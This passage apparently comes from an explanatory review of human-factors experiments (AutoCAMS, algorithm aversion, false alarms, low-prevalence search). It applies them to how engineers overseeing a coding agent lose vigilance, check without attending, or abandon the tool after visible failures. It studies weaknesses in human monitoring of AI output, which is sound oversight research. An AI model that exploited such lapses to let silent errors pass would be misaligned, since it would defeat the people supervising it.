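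The flight-simulator experiment is open to this objection. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also to supervise the automation. They attached no penalty to missing a malfunction. Participants who neglected the meters could reasonably say they were following instructions.

But if the group with constant reliability had monitored less in order to fly better, it should have flown better than the group that caught more failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in steering or fuel management, so monitoring less doesn't seem to have helped. That is decent evidence of real complacency, though a small study could have missed a small benefit.

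In other cases less checking looks reasonable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction. If the confidence is well founded, this follows the cost-benefit rule, since p is lowest in those cases. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overrated their own judgment, so a drop in effort does not prove that people trust the AI too much.

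The rule is incomplete because it counts only the error that a check might catch. Checking also helps the overseer estimate p, which can change without notice when a developer updates the model or a team gives the agent a new kind of work. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. An engineer who still reads two randomly chosen changes a day, and catches 80% of the errors in them, will find the first one after about six working days on average. An engineer who stopped reading because each check on its own was no longer worth the time will find out only when customers report problems.

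## Does seeing a system fail make people check it more carefully?

An engineer who stopped reading an agent's changes because it no longer seemed worth the time should start again if a failure raises their estimate of the error rate. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested a similar prediction in a series of experiments that recorded what people looked at before accepting a machine's advice. They used the simulated life-support system in which students who had experienced missed alarms in training were much more likely to notice the next missed alarm.

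### The life-support task

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the fullest account of the simulation, AutoCAMS. A single operator looks after the air in a spacecraft cabin. Five subsystems, including oxygen and temperature, normally run by themselves, but occasionally a valve jams or a sensor breaks. When that happens, a red alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds, and the alarm stays red if the repair was wrong. Some versions of the aid only diagnose the fault, while the most automated version carries out the whole response as soon as the operator confirms its diagnosis.

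The cabin's readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its data for ten seconds, so researchers can see from the click log which readings each person opened before deciding. Each type of fault has its own symptoms, and the simplest diagnoses take two readings to confirm, while harder ones take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two test interventions, in which the operator adjusts the system to see how it responds. Researchers can compare what a person did with what a complete check required. As in the flight simulator, checking competes with other work, because the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

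The participants were engineering students who spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before using the aid. All of them had been warned that the aid could fail, including those who never saw it do so.

### What an early false diagnosis did

The Berlin group first studied false diagnoses, in work published in 2006 and 2008. Some students received wrong diagnoses while learning to use the aid, and others only heard the warning. Bahner and colleagues report that the students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the 2008 experiment, five of the 24 participants followed a false diagnosis in the test, which is too few errors to show whether the training had prevented any.

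A larger experiment followed, with 88 students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and it appears again as the second experiment in the 2012 paper. The participants and results are the same, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

The students worked with the most automated version of the aid, in four groups of 22. In two groups the aid gave five correct diagnoses and then a false one, and in the other two it gave twenty before the false one. One group of each pair also got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, before the correct ones. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

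Reichenbach and colleagues compared checking in the two groups that had twenty correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for those who had not. The difference lasted the whole two hours. Trust in the aid fell after the failure, then gradually recovered, but checking did not decline as trust returned.

A single bad diagnosis at the start of a session made students check more. When another false diagnosis came at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). This looks like the effect an employer would want from a visible failure.

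But the evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest. If one more student with an early failure had followed the wrong advice, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The result also looks different when the four groups are kept apart:

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
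| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the students who had received only five correct diagnoses before the test. After twenty, the groups differed by one person. The protection may have worn off, or the pattern may be due to chance, and the numbers are too small to tell which. Reichenbach and colleagues argue that the lasting increase in checking reduced the risk of following wrong advice, but they showed that increase only in the two groups with twenty correct diagnoses, which made nearly the same number of errors.

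The table also shows that, among students who had seen no earlier failure, fewer followed the false diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five. If a long good run made people careless, we would expect the opposite, but this difference, too, could easily be chance.

The students were also already checking nearly everything. The rise from 92.0% to 97.4% was small in absolute terms, since there was little room to improve, but it cut the share of skipped readings by two thirds. An engineer who opens one change in ten has much more room to improve, but has also drifted much further from full checking, and the experiment cannot show whether one failure would make that engineer return to it.

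The early failure did not change how long students took to decide. This is only weak evidence that they opened the extra readings without studying them properly. People using this version of the aid in the 2012 paper's first experiment needed only about 21 seconds to deal with a fault, so six percent more checking would add little more than a second.

Neither report shows how often the students rejected correct diagnoses, so the drop from nine errors to two could partly reflect greater suspicion. But suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the students also opened extra readings, and someone who simply distrusted the aid could have rejected its advice without opening any.

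### How the failure came to light

The students' early failure differed from the engineer's failed test. A false diagnosis in AutoCAMS looks like a correct one, so students who rejected it had found the error by checking. Students who accepted it saw the alarm stay red after the repair and learned within minutes that their check had been inadequate. An engineer whose tests catch a bad change has neither found a silent error nor learned of missing one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for planted errors with prompt feedback than for conspicuous failures.

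The timing differed too, because the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, after only a short practice with it. If people form a lasting view of a device when they first use it, as Parasuraman's group suggested, a failure at that point could have a greater effect than one that follows three hundred correct changes. Two of the four groups did see their first failure after a run of correct diagnoses, but the session ended there, so nobody knows how carefully they would have checked the next diagnosis.

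The missed-alarm experiment comes a little closer to the engineer's situation. The students who had only been warned had their first missed alarm after the aid had worked perfectly for nine faults, and they were much better at noticing the next one, three faults later. So a failure after a good run can help people notice the next one, at least when it is of the same kind and comes soon. But no comparison group faced the second missed alarm without the first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Nine faults is also a short run compared with two months of sound code.

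### Opening a reading without taking it in

A student could make every click and still notice nothing. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 diagnosed every fault without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault was not hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right.

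Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, while those who followed the advice spent the same time per reading as when the aid was right. Before the failure, the two groups had spent about equally long on each reading, so a supervisor watching the logs could not have used this measure to predict who would miss the error.

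To find out what such people had taken in, the researchers stopped the 88-student experiment right after the final decision and questioned everyone. Eleven students had followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why they had followed it. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had needed.

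Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", where people keep checking but stop paying attention to the results. The interviews could also mean that the students saw the low nitrogen flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and then remembered a value that matched their decision. The interviews can't rule this out because they took place after the decision. The timing data from the other experiment fit the first explanation better, since people who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

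About half of the errors in the larger experiment came from people whose checking looked perfect in the logs. Seeing a failure would not prevent errors like these if it only made people open more readings. For example, an engineer who goes back to opening every file after a failed test could still miss the line that charges a customer's card a second time.

The logs also show which parts of a check people drop. Over the three blocks with a reliable aid, students in the first experiment sensibly opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. But they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and only 91.1% for the hardest. Those with the most automated aid usually opened the readings for the hardest faults but often left out the test interventions. The engineer's equivalent would be to read the payment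 code but never simulate a timeout, which would expose the double charge. Neither report breaks down the effect of the early failure by the difficulty of the check, so we don't know whether a failure brings back the laborious steps as well as the easy ones.

### Caution about one function at a time

In the missed-alarm experiment, Bahner and colleagues recorded both which faults students caught and what they checked. In the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for those who had only heard the warning. But once the aid displayed a diagnosis, the two groups checked it equally, opening on average 60% of the relevant readings. This fits with the finding that experiencing missed alarms in training did not protect students from the false diagnosis later in the test.

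The group's earlier work found the reverse. Students who had received false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis suggested that they did not monitor the cabin more closely when no alarm was on. In both cases, people became more careful about the function that had failed and kept relying on the other.

The two kinds of checking were also separate within individuals. Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the nine earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But the two sets of students did not differ in how closely they watched the cabin between alarms or in how many missed alarms they noticed.

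These comparisons rest on very few people. The 18% who missed the first silent fault despite their training were 2 of 11 students. The other group had the remaining 12 students, but 80% of them can't have missed the fault, because 80% of 12 is not a whole number. Some of that group's results must therefore be missing from the comparison. The missed-alarm effect is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. The finding that experience with missed alarms had no effect on following false diagnoses is less secure, because a moderate benefit could go undetected in a study of 23 people.

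Bahner and colleagues regard this narrow caution as mostly a good thing. It fits Lee and See's view that well-calibrated trust distinguishes between a system's functions. If only the alarm is unreliable, people have no reason to doubt the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also note that in an earlier experiment by Muir and Moray, by contrast, distrust spread from one function of a system to others. How far caution spreads may depend on how separate the functions seem to the user, and in AutoCAMS an alarm is easy to tell from a diagnosis.

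The practical advice is to let trainees experience a failure of every function. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for a coding agent, whose functions nobody has listed. The engineer might treat the failed test as a failure of the agent in general, of its work on payment code, or only of the one library call that broke. AutoCAMS cannot show which interpretation an engineer would adopt, and that determines whether the failed test affects how carefully they check the code behind the double charge.

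Another experiment suggests that learning about one kind of failure can leave people vulnerable to another. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar process-control simulation. For one group the automation always worked, for another it sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis, and for the third it sometimes missed a fault. A week later, everyone returned for a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. This may be because their training had taught them that the automation sometimes misses faults but that any diagnosis it does give is right.

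This experiment was unusual in leaving a week's gap before the test, which came within hours of the failure in the missed-alarm and 88-student experiments. The groups began the test with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the session. The type of failure mattered more than the training, with wrong diagnoses leading to many more errors than missed faults did.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found the same ranking in a more tightly controlled experiment. Earlier comparisons had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. Participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then failed for the first time by giving either wrong advice or none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced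 accuracy much more, while missing advice mainly slowed them down.

People can usually see when advice is missing and start working the problem out themselves, but wrong advice gives them an answer and a reason to stop looking. Most of a coding agent's silent errors are wrong advice, because the agent submits a finished change whether or not it is correct. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident, which would make some wrong advice more like missing advice. This only helps with errors the aid can flag as uncertain.

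### Two ways to learn from a failure

None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure how an effect fades. One way to fill the gap is to model how a person revises their estimate of the error rate after each output, and calculate how long a single failure would influence them.

Under the first rule, a *running average*, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

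new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output, and w is the weight given to that result. Suppose w is 0.2 and the person begins with an estimate close to zero. One failure raises the estimate to about 20%. Each correct output then lowers it by a fifth, to 16%, then 12.8%, and it drops below 5% after seven correct outputs.

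Under the second rule, *counting*, the person gives every output equal weight. This is Bayesian updating in the simple case where the true error rate never changes. If someone's expectations are equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 100 outputs, they estimate an error rate of 1%. Another failure raises the estimate to 2 in 101, or about 2%, and they then need 99 correct outputs to get back to 1%. They would need the same number if they started with more experience. Someone who has seen 3 failures in 300 outputs moves only to about 1.3% after another failure, but still needs 99 correct outputs to return to 1%, because at that rate there are 99 successes for each failure.

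After a failure, a running average therefore rises sharply but soon falls back, while an estimate based on counting rises slightly and stays higher for longer. In the earlier example, a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, so if each error costs $1,000, checking pays whenever the error rate is above 0.25%. An engineer using the running average would read the next 20 changes after a failure, about a day's work, and then stop. An engineer who counts would already have been reading every change before the failure, since 1% is above the threshold, and would stop only after about 700 correct outputs in a row. If each error costs only $100, checking pays above 2.5%, so the first engineer would read ten changes after a failure and the second would read none.

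The length of the careful period also matters because a longer period gives the person more chance of finding another error, which would start the cycle again. If 1% of changes are faulty, someone who reads 20 of them and catches 80% of the errors has about a 15% chance of finding another error before they stop. Over a hundred changes, the chance is better than even, provided the person reads well enough to find the errors.

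### Which rule people follow

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared these rules with several others, using data from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Students in those experiments classified ships with help from an automated recommendation. After each ship, they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the automation would be correct next time. The automation's accuracy changed without notice and ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the phase and the group. After excluding people who did not seem engaged, the researchers fitted each rule separately to each of 240 students' estimates and penalized rules with more adjustable parameters.

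Counting, a rule that weighs every result equally, best described only 0% to 9% of the students whose estimates clearly favoured one rule, depending on the group. The most recent result affected students' estimates more than equal weighting would predict.

A running average with two speeds was the best description overall, ranking first in seven of the eight groups and second in the other. Under this rule, a person keeps a slow average and a fast one. They normally report the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed. In one typical group, the fast average had a weight of 0.35, the slow one 0.03, and the threshold was 30 percentage points.

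The table applies those values to a person who starts with an estimate of 1%, next to the two simpler rules.

| Correct outputs since the failure | Running average (w = 0.2) | Counting | Two-speed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 99 | about 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Under the two-speed rule, a failure causes brief alarm, then mild concern that takes weeks of light use, or days of heavy use, to disappear. If errors cost $1,000, an engineer who followed the rule would read about 90 changes after the failure, or four and a half days' worth at twenty a day. This extrapolates far beyond the ship experiments, in which the automation was wrong at least one time in twenty, and often much more. They contain no evidence about how people respond to a failure after hundreds of successes.

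The students also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Depending on the group, between 7% and 47% of those with a clear result were best described as not updating their estimates at all. Another 9% to 37% fitted a rule in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then revise it in one step. If overseers vary as much, the same failed test could change one reviewer's habits for a week and have no effect on another's.

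Forgetting old results can be reasonable, because counting is the right method only if the error rate is fixed, and a coding agent's error rate can change with every update. But a weight of 0.2 makes the estimate depend mostly on the last handful of outputs, which is too few to reveal an error rate of 1%. Between failures, a person who weighted results this way would nearly always believe the agent is safer than it is.

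Strickland and colleagues modelled what people said about reliability, but the 88-student experiment suggests that checking may not follow the same course. If the students' checking had followed a running average with a weight of 0.2, the early failure would have stopped mattering by the end of the twenty correct diagnoses. Their extra checking showed no sign of declining. This is evidence against the fast rule as an account of behaviour, but it does not show which slower rule is right, because counting and the two-speed average give similar estimates after twenty correct outputs (1.7% and 2.2% in the table). The estimates separate clearly only after about a hundred correct outputs, and no AutoCAMS experiment continued for that long after a failure.

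The students' checking may not have depended on a running estimate of the error rate. Someone misled by a false diagnosis could decide to open every necessary reading from then on, and keep doing so after the worry has gone. This routine requires little effort in AutoCAMS, where a complete check usually takes a few clicks. The engineer's routine would require much more effort, so the estimated error rate would probably matter more there.

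## When does a visible failure lower trust without improving detection?

The students in the life-support task had to keep working with their aid, and those who saw it fail early checked it more. People who are free to abandon a machine often do so after seeing it fail. They no longer look at its work, so they get no better at finding its errors, and they lose the benefit of whatever it was doing well. Human-factors researchers call this *disuse*, which means not using automation when using it would give better results.

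A failed test could also make the engineer distrust the agent without making them read its work before approving it. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, notes that people use automation they don't trust when their workload is high or their company requires it.

### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. The operators could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that they worked two hours a day for three days, and that one subsystem failed periodically, whether a person or a machine was controlling it.

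Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, with the fault's effect fading exponentially, as it does under the running-average rule. Lee and See distinguish acute faults, which pass, from chronic faults, which persist. Trust drops and then recovers after an acute fault, but during a chronic fault it declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters about as much as its size, and in some experiments a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant one.

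Operators' behaviour changed less than their trust. Dzindolet and colleagues note that once people had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they rarely switched during that session, even after a failure. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. These findings are compatible because a model that includes each person's bias towards manual or automatic control can fit well even if people seldom switch.

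In the fourth experiment of Lee's dissertation, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This counts against the view that visible failures only teach distrust, because distrust can lead people to look more, at least when looking is easy and they still need the plant to run. But Lee also found that some patterns of monitoring were associated with poor performance.

### Abandoning a machine that does better

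Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each answer, they saw an automated aid's answer. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

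But when the aid answered first in a similar experiment, students tended to rely on it too much. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the pattern was the same whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people use an answer given in advance as a substitute for looking. A coding agent also answers first, so an engineer who reviews its work may be more likely to rely on it too much than one would expect from the 81% figure. The comparison is rough because one experiment measured errors on each photograph and the other measured a single choice at the end.

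The best-known evidence that visible failures teach distrust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people used MBA students' application data to predict how well the students had done relative to their classmates. Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each. Another saw a statistical model's predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, which was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

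People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened in three further experiments. In two of them, people's predictions were off by about twice as much as the model's. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

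This reluctance cost people money. In the first experiment, their own predictions would have earned them $1.38 on average and the model's $1.78, so those who bet on themselves gave up more than a fifth of the likely bonus. Trust ratings understated the change in behaviour, because people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in its predictions and the human's, but most of them bet on the human.

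However, these participants had no way to be vigilant, because they had to accept all of the model's predictions or none and could not have identified the wrong ones by checking. The model's errors were also frequent. Its average bonus implies that it came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time, so a typical participant saw it miss by more than that for about 12 of the 15 students. An engineer who sees one failure in three hundred changes and can inspect the code is in a very different position.

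### Does the aversion hold up?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its predictions, even if only slightly, than when they had to use them unchanged or not at all. Engineers can edit an agent's code before accepting it, so a failure should be less likely to make them abandon the agent than the 2015 experiments suggest.

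*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This need not contradict algorithm aversion, because the experiments measured people's starting attitude rather than their reaction to errors. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen the model's results were more confident in its predictions than in the human's. Both sets of results fit the view that people start out well disposed towards algorithms and lose confidence when they see them err.

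Logg and colleagues found that people favored an algorithm's judgment less when the alternative was their own. Forecasting experts also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made the experts less accurate. Lee and See describe a similar pattern with a car navigation aid, whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city. A senior engineer reviewing code is likewise an expert doing familiar work, so a failure may reduce that engineer's trust more than a beginner's.

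### Explaining the failure

In 2003, Dzindolet and another set of colleagues used the camouflaged soldiers to test whether explaining an aid's failures would reduce distrust. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2003 work as showing that feedback about a system's limits helps people avoid both overreliance and disuse. This overstates the finding, because explaining why the aid made errors increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve it. People seem to have excused the errors once they had a reason for them.

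A better explanation would help the engineer decide which changes to check. If the engineer learns that the agent used an outdated version of the library, they can look for the same problem in other changes that use the library. But the explanation could also make the failure feel resolved, and the engineer might go back to approving payment code without reading it.

### Easy errors and dangerous errors

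Errors on easy tasks can damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that made errors either on easy trials or only on difficult ones. Those who saw it make errors on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

A machine that misses an obvious target may still catch a hidden one, because the tasks that are hard for machines can differ from those that are hard for people. An agent might call a function that doesn't exist, a mistake any engineer would spot, and still be good at finding subtle timing bugs. It is natural to assume otherwise because the inference usually works for people, since someone who can't do simple arithmetic probably can't do calculus.

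Visible failures may not keep overseers alert to the dangerous errors. A failure is often visible because the overseer easily recognises that kind of error, or because a test catches it. Those errors would probably not have reached customers anyway. The dangerous ones are in work that the overseer finds hard to judge, and a visible failure may reveal nothing about them.

Suppose two agents each submit 1,000 changes. Agent A makes eight errors that cause immediate crashes and two that are silent. Agent B makes one error that causes a crash and four that are silent. An engineer who judges the agents by visible failures will prefer B, but B has made twice as many errors that only careful checking would catch.

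People may also judge the parts of a job they can't assess by the parts they can. Kim and colleagues cite work by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, who found that trust can spread between stages of a workflow when people can evaluate only some of them. An engineer who understands the user interface but not the payment system might therefore trust the payment code less because of a misplaced button, or more because the interface looks polished.

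### Alarms that cry wolf

Distrust of an alarm can either help or hurt vigilance, depending on which kind of error caused the distrust. Lee and See use Meyer's 2001 distinction between *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which means relaxing when it doesn't. If an alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong, people should comply less. If it often misses problems, they should rely on it less and keep looking for themselves, as the students who had experienced missed alarms did in the life-support task.

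People can lose trust in an alarm's silence as well as its warnings after false alarms, and still perform worse. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance (responding promptly to an alarm) and reliance (monitoring less when the alarm is silent) are fully independent, in which case false alarms would reduce only compliance. In their study, 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

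The engineer's test failed because the agent's code was faulty, so it was not a false alarm. Seeing the test catch the fault could lower trust in the agent and increase reliance on the tests.

False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a second AI reviews the agent's work and flags 95% of faulty changes but also 5% of sound ones. If 10 out of 1,000 changes are faulty, it will raise about 9.5 correct flags and 49.5 false ones, so 84% of its flags will be false. An engineer who checks the first few flags and finds nothing wrong may start dismissing later ones.

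Each flag deserves attention even though most are false, because checking a flagged change saves about $130 on average on the earlier figures ($2 per check, 80% of errors caught, $1,000 per error). Dzindolet and colleagues mention an experiment in which publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. Lee and See describe the message spreading through gossip that suggested false alarms were rarer than they really were. It would be better to tell people how much each correct flag is worth than to understate the number of false alarms.

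Evidence from working air traffic controllers casts doubt on how general the effect is. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might get too close. 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true ones or respond late to them more often, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

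This suggests that false alarms do little damage when people are already watching the underlying situation. Controllers can see on the radar whether two aircraft are converging. An engineer who has stopped reading the code has no comparable picture and depends much more on the flags. The comparison between facilities could also miss a cry-wolf effect about equally strong everywhere, since even a facility with relatively few false alerts might have enough to make controllers sceptical.

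Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. The figures are therefore hard to use as evidence about whether nuisance alerts lead controllers to ignore valid ones, because an alert that got no response may have been a nuisance, or the controller may have wrongly ignored it.

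### What recent studies of AI advice measured

Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko of advice from AI, in which conspicuous errors sharply lowered trust and later corrections partly restored it. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern three decades earlier with a very different kind of machine. Han and Ko's result concerns trust and doesn't show whether people became better at detecting errors.

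In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. Some advisers at first failed to notice an invalid course. In some versions an AI assistant then caught the mistake, and every schedule ended up valid. People had less trust in the advisers who had made the mistake and were less willing to use them again, but they did not trust the AI more when they saw it catch the error. The AI made no errors, so the experiment did not test whether people would judge an AI more harshly than a human for a mistake.

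Kim and colleagues measured ratings and stated willingness to return, but not detection. Dissanayake's group ran an experiment with coding agents in which a silent error followed an obvious one, so they can measure whether overseers deal with the silent error.

### When is lower trust correct?

Distrust is an error only if it goes further than the evidence warrants. One way to work out what a failure should do to trust is to suppose that the engineer doesn't know which of two agents the company has bought:

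| | Conspicuous failures per 1,000 changes | Silent errors per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent | 2 | 5 |
| Unreliable agent | 20 | 50 |

The engineer begins 90% sure that the agent is the reliable one, and so expects a silent error in about 0.95% of changes. If the first change fails its tests, the probability that the agent is the unreliable one rises from 10% to 53% by Bayes' rule, because the unreliable agent fails visibly ten times as often. The expected rate of silent errors triples to about 2.9%, so the engineer is right to trust the agent much less.

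Now suppose the same failure comes after 300 changes without one. The reliable agent had a 55% chance of such a clean run and the unreliable one only 0.2%, so the engineer could already be almost certain that the agent was reliable. The failure raises the expected rate of silent errors only from 0.50% to 0.52%. Losing much trust at this point would be an overreaction, unless the agent or its work has just changed, which would make the clean run weaker evidence.

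The calculation also assumes that an agent with more visible failures makes more silent errors. If the two are unrelated, even a visible failure on the first day is no evidence about silent errors. The relationship can also be negative, as it is for agents A and B.

A failure after 300 clean changes barely alters what the engineer should do. On the same figures as before, a $2 check saves about $4.00 per change before the failure and about $4.20 after it, so the engineer should have been checking all along. Writing the code by hand makes much less sense if it takes $100 of the engineer's time per change, because it avoids an expected loss of only $5.20, even if the engineer never makes a mistake.

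Disuse can do much more harm than wasting time. Dzindolet and colleagues cite cases collected by Parasuraman and Riley in which people ignored warnings they didn't trust, with disastrous results. Disuse can also outlast the problem that caused it. Lee and See suggest that trust in the pasteurization plant's controllers may not have recovered fully because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked. Likewise, an engineer who stops giving the agent payment code after a bad week won't be able to see whether the next version gets it right.

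## Why are rare errors missed even by people who are looking?

The engineer could trust the agent exactly as much as it deserves, read every change, and still miss the double charge because errors are so rare. Most of what psychologists know about this low-prevalence effect comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport checkpoint X-rays, with no time limit on each picture. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

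A more reliable system still lets fewer errors through. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 16 of the 100 targets at 10% prevalence and three of the ten targets at 1%. But someone who assumed the miss rate would stay at 16% would expect only about half as many misses at 1%.

### Two thresholds

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence people need before calling an object a target, and how long they keep checking objects before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner, so they dismiss some targets they look at and never get to others.

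The two losses compound. If an engineer reaches the faulty line in 90% of bad changes and recognises the fault in 90% of those, they catch 81% of the errors. If rarity lowers those rates to 75% and 80%, they catch only 60%.

When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, people raised more false alarms and took much longer to declare a bag clear. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to report no target followed the wave, but their sensitivity stayed the same. If engineers behave similarly, a run of failures would make them search longer and object more readily, but only until failures became rare again.

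Eye-tracking supports two explanations for why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people are also more likely to dismiss a rare target when they do look at it. Researchers still dispute whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that explanation for moving displays.

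Dewis and colleagues suspected that people's minds wander when nothing turns up. They had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering predicted misses so well that knowing how often a T appeared added little. They still think that prevalence has some direct effect. Their evidence also depends on self-reports, and people who sensed a mistake may have been more willing to admit to daydreaming.

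If mind wandering causes much of the problem, interruptions might help here, as they did for Mackworth's clock watchers. Dewis and colleagues suspect that even being asked their question brought people's attention back to the task.

### Slips of the hand

Someone who has answered "no target" fifty times in a row may do so again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), tested whether such slips explain why people miss rare targets. Twenty people looked for a tool among photographs of toys, food, clothing and birds, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

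| Pictures containing a tool | Missed by people who could not correct | Missed by people who could, before corrections | Missed by the same people, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

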